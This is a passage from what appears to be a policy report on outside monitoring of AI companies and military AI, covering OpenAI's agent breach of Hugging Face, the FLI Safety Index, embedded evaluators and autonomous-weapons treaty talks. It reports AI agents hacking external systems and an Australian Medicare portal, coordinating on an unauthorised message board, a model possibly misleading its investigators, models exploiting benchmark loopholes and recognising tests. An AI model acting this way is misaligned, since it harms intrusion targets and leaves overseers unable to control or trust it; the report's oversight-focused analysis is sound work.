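The analysis may be the largest weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand, but a second analysis with another company's model would have been a better safeguard, though it would have given a competitor's product access to OpenAI's records.

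OpenAI's reports fill some of the gaps and reflect poorly on the company. Agents had used an improvised message board since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the alert to the same kind of test, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals.

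The most important question for preventing another incident is probably why nobody stopped the tests. The public has only OpenAI's account of this, and the company says it is still reviewing its response. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that American crash investigators have, required by law if necessary. The comparison is apt because the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and publish its conclusions without the airline's approval.

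### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure, so the public apparently did not learn of it for at least a month.

The METR and Redwood inquiry could not have uncovered the Medicare incident. The period it covered began on 26 June, eight days too late to include it, and its questions concerned only Hugging Face. OpenAI said it chose that date because agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems then. That is a reasonable explanation, but a start date that suits one incident can exclude another.

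Because Hugging Face published its own account, outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date. When the target of an intrusion does not publish an account, monitors depend on the company, a regulator or an employee to disclose what happened.

There may be many more cases. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The count is an allegation in a lawsuit and may include minor events. If it is roughly right, outside researchers have examined very few of the incidents in any depth.

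### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute grades the safety practices of leading AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, the institute gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of Oxford University and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The final scores are averages, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F zero.

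| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

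The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because more careful companies are more willing to answer. But answering also gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators, so part of the gap between the fifth and the last company may reflect cooperation with the institute.

Small changes in the grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and each area counted equally, raising three of the 42 grades by one step would have been about enough to keep OpenAI at a C+. Readers can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

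### Tracking promises

The index also tracks published commitments. It records whether companies report under a G7 process on advanced AI, take part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and follow the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Another indicator is whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, so a company can lose credit partly for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

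The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

This complicates scoring companies against their own promises, because a company can't break a pledge it has already dropped. A tracker that checks only the current policy would reward the company for lowering its standards. Monitors should archive every version and record each weakened promise as a separate finding, as the index does for the pause pledges.

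### Conduct or paperwork?

The index relies mostly on what companies have written about their policies and tests. Only four of its 37 indicators are sets of benchmark results, which require running the models. A few others cover companies' conduct, including how they responded to serious incidents and treated whistleblowers.

The Hugging Face incident provides an unplanned check on the reviewers' grades. In July, the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. They could not have known that, by the institute's June deadline, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board for about three weeks and an internal team had seen some of the activity. The grade may still have been a fair judgement of how widely OpenAI tested its models, but it did not show whether the company could run those tests safely.

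Military use of AI is a new indicator in this edition, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the Minab school strike. Anthropic still received a B- for current harms, the highest grade in that area. The area combines nine indicators, which reviewers could weight as they chose, so readers cannot tell how much the military criticism affected the grade.

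Companies' safety documents are still worth scoring because a published policy gives employees, journalists and courts something to hold a company to. But these documents are becoming less informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm their claims.

Some monitors therefore test the models instead. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

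These results do not match the index very well. Google DeepMind ranked third in the index and xAI seventh, yet the Google model cheated more often than xAI's. On another Gray Swan test, which measured resistance to hidden malicious instructions, two other Google models did best. A single grade for each company hides differences of this size. Behavioural tests can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra may have done. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

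### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). According to Apollo, examining only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

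OpenAI had tried a limited version of this from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. Both used OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in the Hugging Face inquiry, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They found flaws in the system. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

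On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish its findings.

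Apollo's terms are the clearest. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. The staff will have only the access that the agreed work requires, but Apollo can publicly explain the work's conditions and limits, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow review as a broad one.

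In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord without mentioning the September promise. He is right that the access falls short, since OpenAI offers assessors only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the project. Unlike an employee, an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask before following an unexpected lead into another team's records.

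Anthropic has promised METR staff broader access, but it kept much of the most useful evidence from their earlier visit private. So far, neither company has fully granted both broad access and the freedom to publish.

Access alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI employees saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. An embedded evaluator would have needed to notice the same signs, understand them better than the staff did, and persuade someone with the power to stop the run. A right to alert the board or a regulator directly may therefore be as valuable as another month of access.

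### Audit laws and the White House accord

Companies can narrow or end all of these arrangements, so lawmakers have begun to consider duties that companies cannot withdraw from. Illinois's SB 315, for example, provides for audits, but only from 2028, which is too late for models released in 2026 and 2027.

The value of such an audit will depend on the standard the auditor checks the company against. The index's reviewers complained that companies' safety policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. If a company promises to act when risks become "unacceptable" but never defines the word, an auditor will struggle to find a breach.

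California's registry of auditors addresses a different problem: who is qualified to do the work. Very few organisations can currently investigate a frontier model, and METR has taken part in both of the summer's reviews at OpenAI, in the new embedded program, and in the work at Anthropic. A registry could bring in more auditors and make conflicts of interest easier to spot, but being listed does not by itself give an auditor access to a company's records.

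President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has the widest reach of these commitments but is the weakest, because nobody can enforce it in court. It still seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its embedded assessments.

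California's lawsuit may reveal more than any of these arrangements. If it reaches the stage where the parties must exchange evidence, a judge could order OpenAI to produce records that it did not show METR. Some of those records might become public, though companies often ask courts to seal commercial secrets, and a settlement could end the case first.

### Military deployments

These arrangements are unlikely to reveal how an army uses a model. OpenAI's new assessments cover training, testing and use inside the company, and the White House accord covers the companies' own controls. State auditors could examine a developer, but a state cannot order the Pentagon to give them access to a classified network.

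The index considers military use, but its reviewers rely on public reports and company answers. This is a severe limit when the company itself may not know how its system was used. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Amodei, asked about Anthropic's possible role in the Minab strike, admitted he did not know how its system had been used. He also maintained that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. If Anthropic has no record of how the military used Claude, even an auditor with complete access to the company will not find one there.

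An auditor could still examine the company's side of the arrangement, including whether Anthropic or OpenAI tested a model on the kind of work the military bought it for, what the contract forbids, and who at the company can suspend the service. The auditor could also ask how the company would learn that a military customer had broken its rules. If the company relies on the customer to report itself, the auditor could publish that without revealing anything classified.

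## Bringing findings to campaigners, diplomats and legislators

Diplomats and legislators seldom have time to read a full investigation, and a small country may send only one or two people to a disarmament meeting. Monitors therefore condense their findings and try to deliver them before a decision is made. The fullest precedent is the campaign against landmines, which built a permanent research network around a treaty.

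### The Landmine Monitor

The Landmine Monitor is an annual report on who uses, produces, stockpiles and clears antipersonnel mines, and how many people mines kill and injure. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nonprofits, set it up in 1998, a year after states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty requires every member to report each year on its stockpiles and mined areas, but it has no permanent inspectors, so the campaign took on the job of checking those reports.

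Researchers, many of them living in the countries they cover, collect official statements, treaty reports, casualty data and press accounts. Editors arrange the material on each country under similar headings, so a delegate can quickly compare what a government reported with what others observed. More than 80 researchers worked on the first edition, which ran to over 1,000 pages and came out in May 1999, in time for the treaty members' first meeting in Maputo, Mozambique. Later editions have usually appeared shortly before the annual meeting, where a delegate can raise a finding while the government's representatives are present.

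Delegates often quote the Monitor's casualty figures. The 2024 edition, for example, recorded at least 5,757 deaths and injuries in 2023 from mines and other explosives left behind by war. Several governments help fund the research, which suggests they find it useful, though it also gives the Monitor a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Accused governments have often denied the Monitor's claims. When it reported serious allegations that Ugandan forces had used mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2000, Uganda, a member of the treaty, rejected them. Yemen, however, acknowledged in 2013 that a violation had taken place, after journalists and Human Rights Watch had reported that government forces laid mines near Sanaa in 2011.

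A similar monitor for autonomous weapons would be much harder to run. A deminer can photograph and identify a mine, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty have agreed what counts as one, but states have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and no duty to report how many they own. Even for mines, good monitoring cannot keep states in the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave in 2025, mainly because they feared a Russian attack.

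### What reaches a delegate

The conference digest is the fastest product. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes one on the CCW talks. On 28 January 2026, the chair of the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held an online consultation with observers about changes to the draft text. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), dated the same day, describes the meeting. Observers include civil society groups and states outside the convention, so the digest also helps governments that missed the call.

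A digest of the talks records who resisted what, which official summaries often leave out. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes Austria's warning that a poor definition adopted only for consensus could damage the talks for decades. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus. Campaigners write the digest and argue with the speakers in it, so readers have to separate the quotations from the commentary.

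A briefing is short and includes requests for action. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) is about two pages long. It lists the year's three remaining meetings, what states should do at each, three recommendations and the email address of the campaign's head of policy. It covers the evidence in one short paragraph, with links to press investigations of Ukraine, Iran and Gaza.

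That paragraph uses examples that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Its claim that military AI "has been linked in reports to serious harm to civilians" in Iran and Gaza is carefully worded, but the systems in those reports, such as Maven and Lavender, are decision-support systems. A delegate who used these examples in the treaty talks could easily be rebutted.

Side events, held alongside official meetings, let delegates question researchers directly. In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons that 144 states attended, and Stop Killer Robots ran a civil society forum alongside it. The forum had 38 speakers and 180 registrants, including government officials and journalists, according to the group's *Annual Report 2024*. These figures don't show whether any official changed their mind.

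Formal submissions leave a better record. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, he received 58 submissions from states and 29 from civil society. Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, found that 47 of the 58 states (81%) supported some form of prohibition or regulation. This share is not a fair estimate of opinion among all states, because fewer than a third of UN members responded and the campaign had lobbied governments to take part.

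Proposed treaty wording is the form closest to a decision, because delegates negotiate over words. Automated Decision Research argued in one paper that the term for autonomous weapons should omit "lethal", because the word tends to restrict scrutiny to armed conflict and leaves out uses such as policing. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still defined a "lethal autonomous weapon system". It also said such a system can "identify, select, and engage" a target, the narrower formula that India, Japan and Singapore had wanted.

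In a private briefing, a diplomat can admit confusion or ask about a rival's weapons, and a researcher can show material that would expose a source if published. But these briefings leave the least evidence, and nobody outside the room can check what the researcher claimed or whether the diplomat used it. Others can therefore rarely verify a group's claim that a private meeting changed a government's position.

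### Recording state positions

A government that wants to propose negotiations needs to know which other states would support them. Automated Decision Research designed its State Positions Monitor to provide this information. By March 2025 the monitor had profiles of all 193 UN members, as well as Palestine and the Holy See, and the team updates them frequently.

Deciding what a state has committed itself to is the difficult part. A vote can be misleading. The United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, according to Common Dreams, but it opposed a timetable for binding rules in 2026. Regional statements are also hard to classify. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS adopted a communiqué calling for a binding treaty. Mali had announced that it was leaving the bloc but was still formally a member, and it had voted against the UN resolution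 four months earlier. Counting every ECOWAS member as a supporter of a treaty would have misclassified Mali.

Joint statements are easier to track, because a state either signs or does not. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* describes a 2025 statement in which states from several regions declared the expert group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Being ready to negotiate from that text goes further than supporting a treaty in general, and Stop Killer Robots counts the two positions separately. In August 2026, it listed 130 states that supported a binding instrument and a little over 70 that were ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the expert group's final session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate, including 70 CCW parties.

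The number of parties matters because of Article 8 of the convention. The CCW usually works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, but Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views and must convene a conference to negotiate the protocol if a majority agrees. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots put the figure of 65 in its briefing, next to the count of 66, and Human Rights Watch pointed out that 70 was a majority of the parties. This use of the register showed opponents that blocking consensus might not be enough to prevent negotiations.

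The majority was narrow and untested. In August it would have been lost if two states had changed their minds, and in September if six had. A government can also express readiness in a speech and then hesitate when the Secretary-General asks for a written answer. Article 8 provides that the conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which was adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that a majority is enough to convene a conference, but that adopting a protocol there requires consensus.

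### The June exchanges and the joint statement

Decision-support systems have no treaty process comparable to the CCW talks. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was a series of informal UN exchanges on military AI among states, civil society groups and others, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. These exchanges were a better forum than the CCW for the evidence on Lavender and Maven, but participants had no treaty text to amend.

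Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) describes the group's submission and the three statements it delivered, including one in the session on possible new rules. The group asked states for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. It also asked companies to state which categories of personal data they may process for military purposes, on what legal basis and with what oversight. This second request is narrower, but an answer would help monitors, who currently learn about such data mostly from leaks.

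On 16 June, the second day of the exchanges, a coalition of organisations and individuals published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (Amnesty International, 2026). It calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain, and on states to stop using AI tools in targeting. It argues that neither a "human in the loop" nor safeguards built into a model can currently solve the problem. It also asks states to disclose how they use AI in hostilities, which is the demand a reluctant government could most easily meet in part.

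The statement handles evidence unevenly. It cites an NBC investigation into the role of Claude and Maven in the attacks on Iran, and reports of nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first 48 hours, but acknowledges that much about AI's precise role remains unclear. Elsewhere it asserts that real deployments indicate AI is making warfare more violent and destructive, which public evidence doesn't yet establish. The study of US strikes in Somalia, one of the few to compare periods before and after such software arrived, could not separate the software's effect from that of looser rules.

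Access Now, a digital rights group, hosts the list of signatories. Individuals signed as well as organisations, so the total number of signatures exceeds the number of organisations. Amnesty also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their policies on military use, but only OpenAI had replied when the statement came out.

### A fictional attack as a briefing

On 28 July, Airwars and the AI Now Institute published an interactive story about a fictional attack. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) describes the project as a partnership between AI experts, conflict specialists and storytellers. In the story, a man named Christo is rated seven out of ten, and readers can open short notes on the technology at each step of his case.

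The story shows particularly well how an early error affects a later check. The software has flagged 12 sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, the community centre, the army intercepts a text message, and a machine translates part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the translation. The three-minute limit on the review applies only because the threat now counts as imminent, so the doubtful translation has both created suspicion and removed the time needed to examine it.

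Real cases rarely reveal this much, because armies keep most of these steps secret and a witness usually saw only one of them. The fictional version puts no source at risk, and delegates can follow it without accepting one side's account of a particular strike. They can also draw good questions from it for a defence ministry, such as who checks machine translations at night.

The story is weak evidence because its creators chose what happens in it, including that the translator is away and that the operator skips part of the evidence. Airwars writes that the technology is real and that advanced militaries use it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. That doesn't establish that any army has connected these particular tools in this order or gives analysts three minutes. The story also gives no error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a case like Christo's would be common or rare. A delegate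 can use it to explain how a mistake could happen, but would need another source to show that one did.

The press claim that people remain in only two of the six stages does not match the story, which shows them active in at least three. During surveillance, an analyst investigates the phone and tries to check the translation. During identification, an operator confirms Christo's rating and commanders approve a surveillance drone. When trucks arrive at the building, an analyst concludes that their cargo is probably linked to recent attacks, and a recommendation to strike follows. The claim might be defensible if it were worded to cover only formal approvals. Counting stages also leaves out how little time and information those people have.

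### The expert group's final text

The CCW expert group finished its work in September after three years. United Nations transcripts record its chair giving Friday 4 September as the date of adoption, but Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, so the session probably ran past midnight. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced a consensus of 128 states before the text was public. At that point, journalists relied heavily on diplomats and on campaigners who had followed the talks to learn what states had agreed.

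According to Human Rights Watch, the final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version

- leaves out the design and development of weapons,
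- covers only the law of war, where earlier drafts had covered all international law,
- drops a reference to ethics, and
- no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The loss of traceability matters most for outside monitoring. A traceable system keeps records that let someone later work out why it attacked a particular object. Investigators had no access to such records for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A treaty requirement to keep records would not have given outsiders a right to read them, but it would have made it harder for an army to say it had no way of knowing.

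### The Review Conference

The CCW's members held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In a joint appeal with Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol and for meaningful participation by civil society. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the conference did not agree to this.

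Accounts conflict on what delegates agreed. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) describes the mandate as unresolved, but it appeared on the afternoon of 20 November, nearly 12 hours before the talks ended. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát*, a Hungarian summary of reporting by The Guardian, states that delegates failed to agree on an instrument that would have provided a framework for the next two years. They adopted no such instrument, but they did agree to work on one.

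Statements from the officials who closed the meeting are a better guide. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (A News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that states now have a mandate "to elaborate within two years". The conference president, Julien Thöni, likewise describes an agreement to begin elaborating an international instrument. The expert group will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports the same outcome. The A News article gets Thöni's surname wrong, but its account of the mandate fits his own words.

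This is a small step forward. The previous mandate was for the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group can now draft the instrument itself and take a position on its legal status. But drafting a text is not the same as negotiating a treaty, and any recommendation will need consensus. Campaigners had reason to expect more, because the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* had asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

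Counts of how many states wanted more differ. All the numbers in the table appeared in campaign material or press coverage during 2026.

| States | What they did |
|---|---|
| 163 | Supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiating an instrument |
| 152 | Voted for the General Assembly's resolution of December 2023, which confirmed that the laws of war apply |
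| 130 | Had expressed support for a binding instrument by August 2026 |
| About 100 | Backed binding rules within a short time at the Review Conference |
| 76 | Had said by September 2026 that they were ready to move to negotiations |
| 7 | Formally proposed negotiations to the conference |

These figures measure different commitments, and some of the states counted don't belong to the CCW. The ICRC's figure of 163 is the most impressive but the least useful for predicting what would happen in Geneva, because a General Assembly vote commits a government to very little and opponents there can't block the result. The relevant figure for whether the CCW could have used Article 8 is the 70 CCW parties among the 76.

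Russia also limited the meeting by objecting to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to Cyprus Mail. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Nakamitsu called it "very unfortunate" that states could not review how members apply the convention. Such a review would have been an obvious place to use casualty evidence.

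Russia had done something similar two years earlier, in a dispute that was openly about outside observers. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would accept the meeting's rules only if the rules restricted observers. The other states met informally instead. A single government can therefore disrupt the access that monitors need for side events and statements, so sending a written briefing to capitals beforehand is a sensible precaution.

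### Why some governments resist a treaty

Campaigners often attribute governments' resistance to self-interest, and Africanews likewise writes that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop advanced weapons. That is probably true, but governments have also offered arguments that deserve an answer.

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as News notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Russia, the United States and Israel have long argued that this law is sufficient, but states read these duties differently. The ICRC argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the user of such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. If that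 is right, a commander cannot easily judge in advance whether an attack is proportionate. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest rather than ban them.

American officials have argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so protect civilians. This may prove true for some weapons, such as those that defend ships against missiles. Monitors have found no public data showing this for attacks on land, and governments that rely on the argument could publish their own data.

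India has called a treaty premature, partly because the technology and its definition are unsettled. With each year of waiting, more armies will own the weapons a treaty would restrict. But a treaty with a poor definition could exempt the most worrying systems for a long time, which also worried Austria.

Monitors should take most seriously the objection that nobody could verify compliance, which their own work supports. Even with the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators could not show publicly whether software had selected the target in Zaporizhzhia. Campaigners can reply that the Mine Ban Treaty works without permanent inspectors. That comparison is limited because a mine in the ground is evidence of a violation, whereas an operator may have been controlling a drone that could attack on its own. A government that sincerely raises this objection should want traceability restored to the text.

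### Did the evidence change a decision?

Delegates, campaigners and journalists cited plenty of evidence in 2026, including the Zaporizhzhia strike. But a citation doesn't by itself show influence, because a government may quote a finding to support a position it already held. The case for influence is stronger when a decision changed after the finding and the decision-maker connected the two in a statement or document. Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit meets both conditions, because the company's president credited The Guardian's reporting.

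Nothing comparable is public for the CCW. The number of parties ready to negotiate rose from 66 to 70 between August and September, soon after The New York Times published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike. The four additional parties may have declared themselves because of the investigation, because the expert group was holding its last session, or because another government asked them to. States had fixed the timetable well before the strike. The main opponents didn't change their position, and the final mandate reflects that.

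The register of positions may have had more influence than any single investigation, since it showed each hesitant government that it would be joining a majority. Testing this would require interviewing officials from the states that changed position, or seeing those states' internal records. Stop Killer Robots could ask those officials why their governments changed position when they did, and publish the answers, including the unflattering ones.

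Some observers and former military officials think states should now prepare to move negotiations outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines. In 1996, after CCW talks had produced only limited rules on mines, Canada invited willing states to write a stronger treaty within about a year. They did so without Russia, China or the United States. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out the countries whose weapons worry campaigners most, though it might make it harder for those countries' suppliers and allies to help with those weapons.

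### Scientific panels and legislators

Findings about frontier models reach governments mainly through expert reports and direct briefings. The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Independent groups also brief legislators themselves. By December 2025, ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had persuaded more than 100 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

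| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Briefings by independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Independent experts under Bengio | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | The group's own staff |
| Who reviews | Government nominees and outside experts | The panel | Whoever the group chooses, if anyone |
| Who receives it | Governments, mainly around AI summits | UN members, at an annual dialogue on AI governance | Individual legislators and their staff |

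Government nominees can comment on the International AI Safety Report, but its writers control the content, which makes the report harder for a minister to dismiss as campaign material. This process is slow. If model capabilities on some tasks double about every four months, they can double three times between annual editions, so the team has also issued shorter updates. The report draws mainly on published research, so it can make little use of evidence that companies keep private.

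The UN panel has a wider membership, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose models. So neither is set up to judge whether a system like Lavender makes too many errors, although an army's targeting software may contain a model that the experts have studied. Diplomats who want technical advice on such systems still have to rely on institutes, the ICRC and campaign groups.

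A group that briefs legislators directly can act within days and tailor its advice to a particular bill. But nobody else has to review the briefing, and the legislators may not know what it leaves out. Public hearings partly solve this problem. When Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, senators could question them and critics could read the transcript.

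Stop Killer Robots approaches legislators more gradually. By March 2025, 132 parliamentarians from 17 countries had signed its pledge to urge their governments to negotiate a treaty. The campaign sends sympathetic politicians a monthly newsletter and gives small grants to member groups, one of which lobbied parliamentarians in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria. A pledge is easy to sign, and the campaign's annual report doesn't identify any government that changed its position because of one.

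Legislators can demand answers that outsiders cannot, which is more valuable than signing a pledge. House Democrats, for example, asked the Pentagon about Maven's role in Minab, a question that monitors had been unable to settle. Congress could go further and make part of the program's funding conditional on the military recording whether software proposed, ranked or checked each target. A useful briefing would include draft text for that condition.

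## What makes a finding credible

An official who receives a briefing can rarely repeat the research behind it, but can check how the monitor did the work. Seven questions cover most of what matters:

- Can a reader trace each claim to its original source?
- Did the monitor keep the original files, and can it show that nobody has changed them?
- How confident is it in each claim?
- Which other explanations did it consider, and why did it reject them?
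- Did the accused army or company have a chance to reply?
- Does the monitor publish its corrections?
- Could someone else repeat the work?

Few findings about military AI pass all seven tests. The Lavender investigation, for example, reported where its sources disagreed, and the Israeli army replied to it, but readers cannot trace the officers interviewed or repeat the interviews. An official should have less confidence in a claim that fails a test, but need not dismiss it. Published corrections are a good sign, because a monitor that has worked for years without publishing any has probably missed or hidden its mistakes.

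The confidence a finding needs depends on the decision it will inform. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim is more likely true than false. UN commissions of inquiry often use a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". A delegate who only wants to ask a government a question needs even less confidence.

Monitors could also define the words they use to express confidence. American intelligence agencies have a written scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55–80%. When CSIS wrote that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, a reader could have taken that to mean anything from 55% to 95%.

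### The Berkeley Protocol

The best-known standard for open-source investigations is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. OHCHR published the final version in 2022. The protocol is for investigators whose material may end up in court, and its principles should still apply when the software changes.

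| Stage | What the protocol asks investigators to do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Assess the risks, find out who in the area posts online and who doesn't, and write a plan |
| Online inquiry | Start from a research question, record assumptions as assumptions, and search in all relevant languages |
| Preliminary assessment | Decide whether an item is relevant, reliable on its face, safe to collect and likely to disappear |
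| Collection | Save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page, and ideally a hash |
| Preservation | Keep an untouched original, work only on copies, and log everyone who has held the item |
| Verification | Check the source, the file and the content separately |
| Analysis | Interpret the material, document any processing, and identify gaps |
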